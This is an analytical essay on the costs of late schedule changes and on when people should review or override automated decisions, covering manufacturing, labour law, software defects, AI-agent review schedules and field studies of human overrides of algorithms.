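A *frozen period* is the time before execution when schedule changes are banned or allowed only by exception. Freezing avoids disruption but can increase production and inventory costs, because planners cannot improve the schedule during that time. Using simulation, Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) found in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* that freezing up to half the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on these costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing a set number of orders worked better than freezing a set number of weeks.

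The result suggests that a factory can give its suppliers a good deal of stability at almost no extra cost. But the study assumed that demand was known in advance. When demand is uncertain, the factory needs enough safety stock to last while the plan is frozen, and a longer freeze requires more of it.

Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, modelled this trade-off for a single product. They let the cost of a change depend on how many periods ahead it falls. Their simpler product takes three periods to assemble from four parts. Two of the parts need decisions twelve periods before the product is finished, and the other two need them ten periods before. With the cost setting that Lin and colleagues call low, adding 15 units to an order costs the following:

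| Periods until the units are due | Cost of adding 15 units |
|---|---|
| 12 or more | 0 |
| 11 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 10.95 |
| 5 | 22.38 |
| 3 | 30.00 |
| Fewer than 3 | Prohibitive |

This curve combines most of the shapes. It is flat while the factory has nothing to undo, rises gently when a change affects two parts, and more steeply once it affects all four. It then jumps sharply when assembly begins. Lin and colleagues built the curve from the product's parts and lead times, but they chose its overall height arbitrarily and assumed that late changes were prohibitive. It therefore illustrates how disruption cost could accumulate, but doesn't show that it did so in any real factory.

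The best frozen period was at least as long as the whole lead time for parts and assembly when changes were expensive, and as short as possible when they were cheap. Larger forecast errors raised total costs but hardly altered the best frozen period. Such errors make a long freeze more expensive because it needs more safety stock, but they also make the corrections outside the freeze larger, and the two effects roughly cancel out. However, Li and Disney report that Tang and Grubbström found forecast errors do affect how long to freeze, especially when the factory holds the wrong amount of safety stock.

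Lin and colleagues also found that frequent replanning can be worthwhile even when changes are expensive. If the frozen period is long, each replanning adds only a short stretch of schedule to it, far enough ahead that changes cost little. A planner can therefore revise often without much disruption, as long as the near-term schedule stays fixed.

Many companies simplify this with *time fences*, dates at which the rules for changing a schedule become stricter. Fences treat a gradual increase in disruption as a few steps, which makes them easy to apply but inaccurate for individual cases. If a customer cancels an order and every part fits another model, a late change may disrupt almost nothing, yet the planner still has to ask for an exception, which adds effort and a personal burden. Freezing a schedule can also move costs to someone else. Li and Disney cite research in which the schedule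 that was best for a manufacturer often harmed its supplier.

### New York City's price for a late change

The premiums that New York's fast-food employers owe for late changes amount to a cost curve written into law. New York City's notice to workers gives the full scale, per change:

| Notice given | Extra hours | Different times, same hours | Fewer hours or a cancelled shift |
|---|---|---|---|
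| 14 days or more | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 7 days to just under 14 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 24 hours to just under 7 days | $15 | $15 | $45 |
| Less than 24 hours | $15 | $15 | $75 |

Employers pay a larger premium for cutting a worker's hours than for adding to them, and only the premium for cuts jumps on the last day before the shift. This may be partly because workers can refuse extra hours but can't refuse a cut, which loses them wages. Employers owe no premium if a flood, a power failure or a threat to safety closes the restaurant, or if they must pay overtime for the changed shift.

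The premiums are a political estimate of the disruption, so they aren't evidence of how fast disruption rises as the shift approaches. They also match individual cases poorly. An employer pays the same $45 for cancelling a shift two days ahead as for cancelling it six days ahead, even though the worker has much less time to find other work. Cutting one hour from a shift costs as much as cancelling all of it.

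Ten US jurisdictions have laws of this kind, according to *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026), but their rules differ. In Seattle, an employer who cancels a shift with less than 14 days' notice owes half the lost pay. For a worker on $20 an hour, that is $80 for an eight-hour shift and $10 for a single hour. The charge depends on how many hours are cut, but it is the same whether the employer gives 13 days' notice or one. New York's separate law for shops is closer to a frozen period. It bans employers from cutting hours with less than 72 hours' notice and requires a worker's written agreement to add any.

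### What employers did when late changes had a price

Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, studied five of these laws using surveys of more than 87,000 hourly service workers over seven years. They compared how schedules changed for workers covered by a law and for similar workers elsewhere. The share of covered workers who got at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, from 45%. The share who had a shift's timing changed fell by about 7 points, from 65%, although this result was weaker when the data were weighted in some other ways. Cancellations did not fall measurably.

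On average, the laws made employers decide earlier and probably made them change shift times somewhat less. The effects were largest in New York, where the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points. New York also had the largest estimated fall in cancellations. Its steep premiums could explain this, but Schneider and colleagues point to the city's strong enforcement as a likely explanation, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

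Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* is less encouraging. Only 31% of New York fast-food workers in its data reported two weeks' notice, and Seattle was the only place where covered workers were significantly more likely than uncovered workers to get it. The data compare the two groups after the laws took effect, so they can't show how much notice changed for either group and don't refute the 25-point rise. The 31% figure does suggest that many New York restaurants still publish schedules late.

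Schneider and Harknett summarise a study by Kwon and Raman of scheduling data from three large employers in Philadelphia, Chicago and Los Angeles. The average notice workers got of their schedules grew by 6% in Philadelphia and Los Angeles and by 35% in Chicago, where a minimum wage rise at about the same time may have contributed. But workers' days and starting times became no more regular.

A premium can influence managers only if they expect to pay it. Equitable Growth's *Payment for schedule changes under Fair Workweek laws in three U.S. cities* (2025) reports a survey that asked workers whether they had received any compensation the last time a manager changed their hours. Among New York fast-food workers covered by the law, 87% had been compensated for a shift cancelled before the day, but only 28% for a shift cut short on the day. If those who were paid got the full premium, a same-day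 cut cost the employer an average of $21 (28% of $75), while a cancellation a few days ahead cost about $39 (87% of $45). In practice, employers may therefore have paid less on average to cut hours on the last day, when the legal premium was highest.

Interviews with managers in Seattle suggest that one reason is a misunderstanding of the law. Many believed they owed nothing if they asked for volunteers to go home early, which is wrong under every city's law. The interviews also show that a premium need not discourage late changes. One clothing-shop manager avoided extending shifts because of the extra pay, but another advertised it to persuade people to stay, which made late changes easier to arrange.

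### Are late software fixes more expensive?

Software engineers have long believed that errors cost far more to fix when they are found late. The best-known evidence is a chart in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) by Barry Boehm, an American software engineer. It combined data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery on larger projects and less steeply on small ones. The usual explanation is that later decisions build on earlier ones. If one sentence in the requirements (the statement of what the software must do) is wrong, correcting it may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the user manual.

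Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced most citations of this rule to Boehm's book and related works. One later paper listed nine sources for it, of which only Boehm's was based on real project data. Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged how long they worked and when each defect arose and was removed. The table gives the median minutes needed to find, fix and check a defect.

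| Defect arose in | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The study found no consistent rise in the time needed to fix defects found later. The only statistically reliable increase was for planning errors that survived until unit testing, which checks pieces of code separately. Those errors took three times as long to fix. The method should, if anything, have exaggerated the time needed for late fixes, because it divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects found, and a long test may find few.

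The table doesn't prove that the curve is flat, though. Requirements errors took about twice as long to fix in the two later tests as in the first review, and the 90th-percentile fix time rose from 42 minutes in review to 126 in system testing. Fix times varied so widely that the statistical tests could easily have missed a moderate rise, though not a hundredfold one.

These projects might also differ from Boehm's. The median team had six people, and half the projects lasted 61 days or less, which left little time for other work to build on a mistake. All used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. The records also end before delivery. Once customers rely on a program, a correction may disrupt their work too. In workshops on defects, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that on large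 projects, fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones, but nobody has published the data behind those figures. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also found a steep rise before delivery, and that their own data should have shown it.

The study also measured only working time. This includes the developer's effort and the reworking of code that relies on the error, but not the effects of a postponed launch or a frustrated customer. Even if late fixes take developers no longer than early ones, they may still cause more disruption for everyone else.

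Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may have existed only in the era of punched cards, may occur only in very large systems, or may have weakened as tools and methods improved. The mechanisms described earlier make the last explanation plausible. Dividing a program into modules limits how far a change spreads, and short development cycles leave less time for other work to build up on a mistake. Automated tests make checking a correction less work. Version control keeps the old alternatives available, as it does when an AI agent edits files.

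Some decisions in a project still become more expensive to change as work proceeds. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier. A mistake in its basic design may soon become too expensive to correct, but engineers can revise the software for its radar displays much later if they have clearly defined how that software connects to everything else.

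## When is the best moment to ask a person?

Automated decisions are usually harder to override later, which is a reason to ask the reviewer early. But the reviewer knows less early on. A ward manager who checks a roster ten weeks ahead can't tell which patients will be on the ward for a given night shift, while on the afternoon before the shift she has the patient list. The best moment to ask depends on how much the reviewer's information improves over time and how much harder it becomes to act on it.

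### The override threshold

Suppose a wrong decision loses *L* if it goes ahead, and the reviewer can override it at lead time *t* for *c*(*t*). Here *c*(*t*) leaves out the effort of examining the proposal, which she spends whatever she decides. If she thinks the proposal is wrong with probability *q*, approving it costs *qL* on average and overriding it costs *c*(*t*). She should override when

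*q* > *c*(*t*)/*L*

If an override costs $20 and a wrong decision loses $100, the reviewer should override when she thinks the chance of error is above 20%. If the override cost rises to $75, she needs to be more than 75% sure the decision is wrong. Once the cost reaches $100, the same as the loss, overriding isn't worthwhile even if she is certain, and the decision has passed its commit point.

Meteorologists have long used the same rule, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with AI, credits to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) applies it to an outdoor event, which the organiser should cancel if the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of cancelling divided by the loss from a washout. Because only the ratio matters, a village fair that would pay $200 to avoid losing $1,000 and a festival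 that would pay $200,000 to avoid losing $1 million should both cancel when the chance of bad weather exceeds 20%.

The rule assumes that an override fully corrects a faulty proposal, and that overriding a sound one wastes only *c*(*t*). If the reviewer's replacement for a sound proposal causes additional harm *M*, the threshold becomes (*c*(*t*) + *M*)/(*L* + *M*). With *M* at $50, the 20% threshold rises to 47%.

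Asking a person is useful only if their answer might change the decision. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compares two weather models as guides to when to protect against heat. In much of central Europe, temperatures stayed too low for either model to recommend protection, so both led to the same costs, and a more accurate model would not have reduced them.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, use this idea to choose which cases a program should pass to a person. For each case, they subtract the expected cost of referring it from the expected cost of letting the program decide alone. The cost of referring includes the person's time and her expected mistakes. In their example, a false alarm costs 8, a missed threat costs 12 and a referral costs 0.5. Suppose the person is right 90%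 of the time. If the program puts the chance of a threat at 40%, deciding alone costs 4.8 on average and referring costs 1.46, so the program should ask. At 5%, deciding alone costs 0.6 and referring costs 1.32, so it should not.

Since people make more mistakes when they have more cases, Kaza and colleagues repeat the calculation for every possible workload and choose the one with the lowest expected loss. In their experiment, volunteers classified objects on a simulated radar screen under time pressure. The teams did better when the program chose referrals this way than when it ignored its observations of each object.

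### An early look or a late one

In an invented example, rostering software assigns a nurse who can't operate a dialysis machine to a Saturday night shift. There is a one-in-five chance that the ward will have a dialysis patient that night, in which case the hospital loses *L* by calling in a specialist at the last minute. The manager can prevent this by swapping in a trained colleague, which costs $20 ten days ahead, $45 three days ahead or $75 twelve hours ahead. She can also check the expected admissions, which correctly indicate whether there will be a dialysis patient 65% of the time at ten days, 80% at three days and 95% at twelve hours. An unnecessary swap has no additional cost.

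Suppose 20 out of 100 of these Saturdays have a dialysis patient. Ten days ahead, the admissions list correctly flags 13 of the 20 and wrongly flags 28 of the other 80. If the manager acts on every warning, she makes 41 swaps for $820. With *L* at $100, she avoids $1,300 in losses, for a net saving of $480, or $4.80 per Saturday. Twelve hours ahead, the list correctly flags 19 Saturdays and wrongly flags only 4. Her 23 swaps then cost $1,725 and avoid $1,900 in losses, for a net saving of only $1.75 per Saturday.

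| | 10 days | 3 days | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the proposal is wrong after a warning | 31.7% | 50.0% | 82.6% |
| Chance it is wrong after an all-clear | 11.9% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Threshold if *L* = $100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Average saving if *L* = $100 | **$4.80** | $1.60 | $1.75 |
| Threshold if *L* = $160 | 12.5% | 28.1% | 46.9% |
| Average saving if *L* = $160 | $12.60 | $11.20 | **$13.15** |

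In every column, the threshold lies between the two probabilities above it, so the manager should swap after a warning and leave the roster alone after an all-clear. With $100 at stake, the early look is best because swaps are cheap then. With $160 at stake, the late look is best because it catches six more dialysis patients per 100 Saturdays, and avoiding each of those losses is worth more. The early and late looks are equally good at about $151.

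Higher stakes don't always favour waiting, though. Above about $275, the manager should swap in the trained nurse at ten days without looking at the list, because even the 5% of cases that the late check misses would cost more than routine early swaps. A higher initial chance of error has the same effect. If three Saturdays in ten had a dialysis patient, an all-clear at ten days would still leave an 18.75% chance of one. With $160 at stake, that is above the 12.5% threshold, so the list could not change her decision. Swapping at once would save $28 on average, against $21.60 for a late look. In such cases, it is better to change the software so that it proposes a trained nurse than to ask the manager every week.

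The example uses only three dates. When the cost of overriding a decision rises in steps, as it does with New York's late-change premiums, the best time to ask a person is just before one of the increases.

### What a second look adds

The manager could also check at ten days and again at twelve hours. Suppose the two lists err independently. With $160 at stake, she should still swap at once after an early warning. After an early all-clear, she can leave the roster alone and check again. If the later list shows a warning, the chance of a dialysis patient is 72%, above the 46.9% threshold, so she should swap.

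This plan saves $16.30 per Saturday, $3.15 more than the best single look. She needs the second look on only 59 Saturdays in 100, so it is worth doing if checking the list costs less than about $5.30 of her time. With $100 at stake, the second look adds nothing. The chance after an early all-clear and a late warning is still 72%, but the threshold at twelve hours is 75%, so she wouldn't act on what she learned.

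The prospect of another look also changes the early decision. Jewson and colleagues work this out for an organiser who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or at a higher price on Friday, after another forecast. In the terms used here, let *c*₁ be the cost of overriding now and *c*₂ the cost of doing so later. Let *r* be the chance that the later information will lead the reviewer to override, and *m* the chance that the proposal is wrong if it doesn't. She should override now only if

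*c*₁ < *rc*₂ + (1 − *r*)*mL*

The right-hand side is the average cost of waiting. After an early all-clear with $160 at stake, *r* is 15.7% and *m* is 0.7%, so waiting costs about $12.70. Swapping immediately costs $20, and approving the roster with no second look costs about $19. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth about $6.30, and it raises the threshold for acting at ten days from 12.5% to 21.5%. Between about 4% and 21.5%, the manager should wait and look again later.

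Economists call this benefit *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. If building is irreversible and people will later know more about the land's worth, leaving it alone has a value that a calculation from present knowledge omits. Jewson and colleagues draw a parallel with Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, in which an investor can buy now or wait for news. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) makes the same correction to hurricane planning by replacing a single choice about whether to prepare with a series of choices, because forecasts improve as the storm approaches.

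A choice has option value if it leaves the other choice open. On the ward, letting the assignment stand leaves time to swap later. When an AI agent is about to permanently delete files, the user can refuse now and still approve later, but cannot undo the deletion. The same reasoning therefore supports waiting before changing a roster and before approving a deletion.

A reviewer needs to know how reliable her later information will be to use the rule, and she rarely knows this. Jewson and colleagues could estimate it from the errors of past forecasts. Their method did at least as well as three simpler strategies in every case on artificial weather data. It also did better overall on real temperature forecasts, although one of the simpler strategies beat it for some costs and losses. Few offices keep a comparable record of how often their reviewers' early doubts proved right.

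### Several reviews of one long task

Many tasks for AI agents consist of a long series of steps, and a person can review the work at several points. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study where to put a fixed number of reviews. An agent produces a piece of work, such as a report, in *T* stages. The person knows what she wants but hasn't fully told the agent. At each of *K* reviews she reads everything so far and gives feedback, after which the agent revises the work and continues. The model makes five main assumptions:

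- What the person wants at a later stage doesn't depend on the drafts the agent produces in the meantime.
- The expected error in a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- This error grows with every stage the agent works alone.
- A review reduces the error in each newly reviewed stage to a fixed fraction κ of what it was.
- Later reviews cost more, because there is more to read.

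The best schedule minimises the total squared error in the finished work plus the total cost of the reviews. Luo and Ding prove that in any such schedule, the gaps between reviews never get shorter, counting the stretch before the first review as a gap. Delaying the first review by a stage while keeping the other gaps the same lengthens every review, whereas delaying the last review lengthens only that one. If reading costs nothing, the gaps are equal or differ by one stage. If reading costs rise steeply enough, all the reviews come at the start.

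They also give a method for finding the best schedule when error grows steadily and a review costs an amount proportional to the work completed. It needs only κ and a second number, η, the cost of reading one stage's work relative to the error that each unsupervised stage adds. Take ten stages, two reviews, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. Let *d*₀ be the number of stages before the first review, *d*₁ the number between the two reviews and *d*₂ the number after the second. Both reviewed stretches must contain at least one stage, so the method starts from (1, 1, 0) and adds the other eight stages one at a time wherever they cost least. The cost of adding a stage is

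- 0.5(*d*₀ + 1) + 1 in the first stretch, where it delays both reviews
- 0.5(*d*₁ + 1) + 0.5 in the second, where it delays one
- *d*₂ + 1 in the last, where no review will reduce the error

| Stages so far (*d*₀, *d*₁, *d*₂) | Cost of one more stage in each | Where the next stages go |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | One in the last stretch |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.0, 1.5, 2.0 | One in the second |
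| (1, 2, 1) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | One in each |
| (2, 3, 2) | 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 | One in the first and one in the second |
| (3, 4, 2) | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | One in any of the three |

The final tie produces three equally good schedules, with reviews after stages 3 and 7, 3 and 8, or 4 and 8. Each has a total cost of 19.

All three leave the last two or three stages unreviewed. The theorem doesn't restrict this stretch, and Luo and Ding remark that putting the last review at the very end is appealing in practice. In this example, that raises the total from 19 to at least 22.5. It also increases the error, because two reviews now have to cover ten stages and the agent works alone for longer before each. If a review removed 90% of the error instead of half, the best schedule would change to reviews after stages 2 and 9.

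A final check may still be necessary for reasons the model omits. The model adds up the errors from all stages and treats the last stage like any other. If the last stage sends the report to a client or makes a payment, an error there may do far more harm than one in an early draft. The threshold rule would then support a separate sign-off just before that stage.

The gaps between reviews widen because the model assumes that the reviewer rereads everything each time. Rereading achieves nothing in the model, since a stage improves only at the first review that covers it. If she read only the new material, the total amount of reading would depend on where the last review fell but not on how she spaced the earlier ones. The reviewed gaps would then be equal or differ by one stage. Rereading makes more sense for an essay, where a new paragraph can contradict an old one, than for a batch of separate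 invoices.

### Testing the schedules with language models

Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews each, and one with none, on two ten-stage tasks. In the first, an AI agent wrote the section on earlier research for each of 40 conference papers from only the paper's title and abstract. The reviewer could compare the draft with the paper's original section. In the second, an agent built ten web pages from short instructions, and the reviewer had a fuller description of what each page should contain. Language models acted as the agent, the reviewer and the judge, and no people took part. The judge scored each result from 1 to 10.

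| Reviews after stages | Quality, research section | Reading cost | Quality, web page | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | **7.74** | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | **5.06** | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

In the first task, reading cost is the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) the reviewer read. In the second, each review adds its stage number to the reading cost, so a later review adds more by definition.

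Any set of reviews was much better than none. Timing made no clear difference to the research sections, where the five schedules scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Timing did matter for web pages. Three late reviews produced worse pages than reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and required more than twice as much reading. Three reviews at the start also did badly, presumably because the agent then built seven stages without review.

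These results support starting reviews early but provide little evidence on whether the gaps between them should widen. The schedule that the paper labels uniform, with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, has gaps of 2, 3 and 3, so it also satisfies the theorem. Only the late schedule violates it. On the web pages, reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 scored higher than reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, where the gaps widen more sharply. The difference between 7.56 and the top score of 7.74 is smaller than the standard error of either score.

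Luo and Ding also show that their method can produce the winning schedules for suitable values of κ and η, but they chose these values to fit rather than measuring them. The schedule that won on research sections is optimal only if a review removes at least 69% of the error, while the one that won on web pages is optimal only if a review removes no more than a third. Yet reviews helped the web pages far more, raising their scores by up to 3.4 points compared with 1.1 for the research sections. This doesn't refute the theory, because a judge's score isn't the squared error in the model, but it gives no reason to trust the fitted values.

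### When one mistake spoils the rest

In many computer tasks, an error makes later steps harder to get right, unlike a poor draft in Luo and Ding's model. If an agent selects the wrong travel date, every later booking is wrong as well. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model this kind of task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

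The model counts the time the user spends on each check and, if something is wrong, the time needed to find the error and redo the work. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 60% of the time, but five steps 77% of the time. A check after step 5 adds a little time to every run, but if the agent has already gone wrong, the user finds out before it builds five more steps on the error. The method works backwards from the end of the task, calculating at each point which next check would minimise the expected time to finish. If the agent changes its plan, the software can repeat the calculation for the remaining steps.

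This model differs from Luo and Ding's in two ways that affect the schedule of checks. Users don't reread steps they have already verified, so a check doesn't take longer just because it comes later. The task also always ends with a check, because the aim is to get a correct result in the least time. If the agent is more likely to fail at particular steps, the best times to check depend on where those steps fall, and the gaps between checks need not widen.

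Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that edited images, filled a shopping cart and played a cooking game. Each person worked both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut task completion time by an average of 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The researchers had fixed the agents' speed and accuracy in advance, so the software had more information about them than it would in ordinary use.

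Both models also assume that reviews work reliably. Luo and Ding's reviewer always removes the same share of the error, and Zhou and colleagues treat a step as correct once the user has verified it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its user studies, people who read records of an agent's work missed small but important errors. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A check that is likely to miss an error takes just as long but is less useful, and users who trust the verified steps will later look for the error in the wrong place.

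### Checks that respond to events

A review schedule set before the work starts can't take account of what happens during it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines fixed checkpoints with two other kinds of review. An agent can request a review when it needs human judgement, and the software coordinating several agents can start one when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. A warning sign raises *q*, which under the threshold rule may justify an override long before the next planned review.

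*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a procedure that ties the agent's checks to particular events. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities. If an important choice remains open, it asks the user before starting any work that depends on the answer, when a correction still takes little work. Before reporting its results, the agent reviews its own work if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or run for five minutes, not counting time spent waiting for the user. It also reviews failures and significant changes to the task. These later reviews take none of the user's time unless the agent finds something to ask about, but they depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes.

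Designers lack most of the numbers they need, whichever method they choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) presents a model of where to place human approval, in which spacing out reviews makes sense only when errors spread to later actions and the expected harm from one unreviewed action is less than the cost of a review. According to the paper, nobody has measured either the harm or the rate of spread for agents in real use. An organisation could start by recording when reviewers raise each objection, what the change costs at that point and whether the objection proves right.

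## When people override a system, are they right?

An override is right if the reviewer's decision turns out better than the system's proposal would have. Checking this means comparing two outcomes, but usually only one of them happens. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant on bail and the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains ten of them. Of the 90 she releases, 12 miss a hearing or commit a new offense. If six of the ten she detained would have done the same, her overrides prevented a third of the failures. If only one would have, she jailed nine people needlessly. The court's records would be the same in both cases. This is the problem of *selective observation*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. It affects harsh overrides more than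 lenient ones. When a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court can record what that person does next, so a court that counted only visible failures would catch its judges' lenient mistakes but miss their needless detentions.

Researchers have found two main ways round this problem. A company can ignore a random share of its reviewers' overrides and compare the results with those for similar products where the overrides stood. Courts have to follow judges' orders, but if cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can use the behaviour of people released by one judge to estimate how similar people detained by another would have behaved.

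### Ignoring overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran a trial at a US seller of car parts. The company's software used sales histories, local car registrations and the weather to flag underperforming products for removal from each store. Its buyers rejected more than half of these proposals and kept the parts in stock. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, and the stores where the company followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

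For newly launched parts, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history to learn from for these parts, but the buyers could learn about demand from manufacturers. Owners usually take cars under warranty to dealers for repairs, and dealers buy parts straight from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see demand for a new part before independent shops do. Interviews confirmed that buyers often talk to manufacturers about this demand. The trial doesn't prove that these conversations caused the gain, but the buyers lost money on mature and declining parts, where the software had plenty of data, as one would expect if the conversations were their main advantage.

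*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mixture at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower the price. Their overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. A manager may spot a fashion before it shows up in the sales data, but managers also apply the same discount in every country instead of setting each country's separately.

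Huelden and colleagues ran two trials in which they blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. The smaller trial covered only the less promising half of the overrides, to limit the commercial risk. Overrides were ranked by the difference in profit margin that the company forecast between the algorithm's price and the manager's. This trial lasted 15 days and included about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The larger trial lasted 13 days, included about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treated group. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

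| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trial, less promising half | −60% | +237% |
| Larger trial, all | −38% | −13% (not statistically reliable) |
| Larger trial, less promising half | −21% | +11% (not statistically reliable) |
| Larger trial, more promising half | −51% | −32% |

The last row is the best evidence that some overrides helped, since blocking them cost Zalando about a third of its profit on those products. The evidence that the other half did harm comes mainly from the smaller trial, where the 237% makes the effect look larger than it was because the percentage was calculated from a small base. With the overrides in place, some of those products would have made a profit and others a loss, and the two partly cancelled out.

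Both trials were also short. If a manager cuts a price to clear stock before the season ends, some of the benefit may come after two weeks. Three of the four researchers work at Zalando, though the results don't consistently favor either its managers or its algorithm.

The company's own forecasts could pick out the good overrides, so the algorithm had the information to choose those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues suggest that it was stopped by safety limits, such as a cap on how much a price can change from one week to the next, which guard against a badly wrong forecast. A manager who knows the product can judge that a bigger cut is safe. If this explanation is right, some of the best overrides were cases where managers chose prices that the software had already predicted would do better. The trials did not test it.

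Warehouse packers also depart from their instructions for good and bad reasons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software specifies which box packers should use and how to fill it. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and had a better solution. Other times they could not or would not carry out a complicated packing plan and took a larger box.

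Sun and colleagues then built software that predicted which orders packers would move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the orders the new software targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old version, and packing took 4.5% less time. The trial changed the instructions but left packers free to depart from them, so it can't show what share of the departures were right. Better instructions did lead to fewer overrides and faster work, which suggests that the original instructions were part of the problem.

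### Comparing judges who see similar cases

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again before the case ends, so there is an unusually clear measure of a good decision. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends detention in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

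A judge might override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees about who is dangerous. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

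She would have detained some of that 80%, so their conduct is missing from her record. But judges work in rotating shifts, and chance largely decides who hears a case within a given shift. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. For each judge, the researchers therefore plotted the share of these lower-risk defendants she released and the share of those released who went on to commit misconduct. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for all the defendants the algorithm would release. They repeated this step at different cut-offs to produce a comparison for every judge.

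At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That estimate barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, and it was at least 87% when they relied less on extrapolation. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main result in the 2025 journal version.

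They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This finding is less certain. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken literally, these figures mean that the jailed defendants would have been less likely to commit misconduct than the released ones. But the standard error is one point for the 14.7% estimate and 14 points for the 69% estimate.

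The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides. The method scores each judge on all her decisions together, so a judge who made several excellent overrides and more poor ones would still count among the 90%. It also compares the algorithm alone with judges who have seen its recommendations and are influenced by them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

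### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain their success, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm with all the others.

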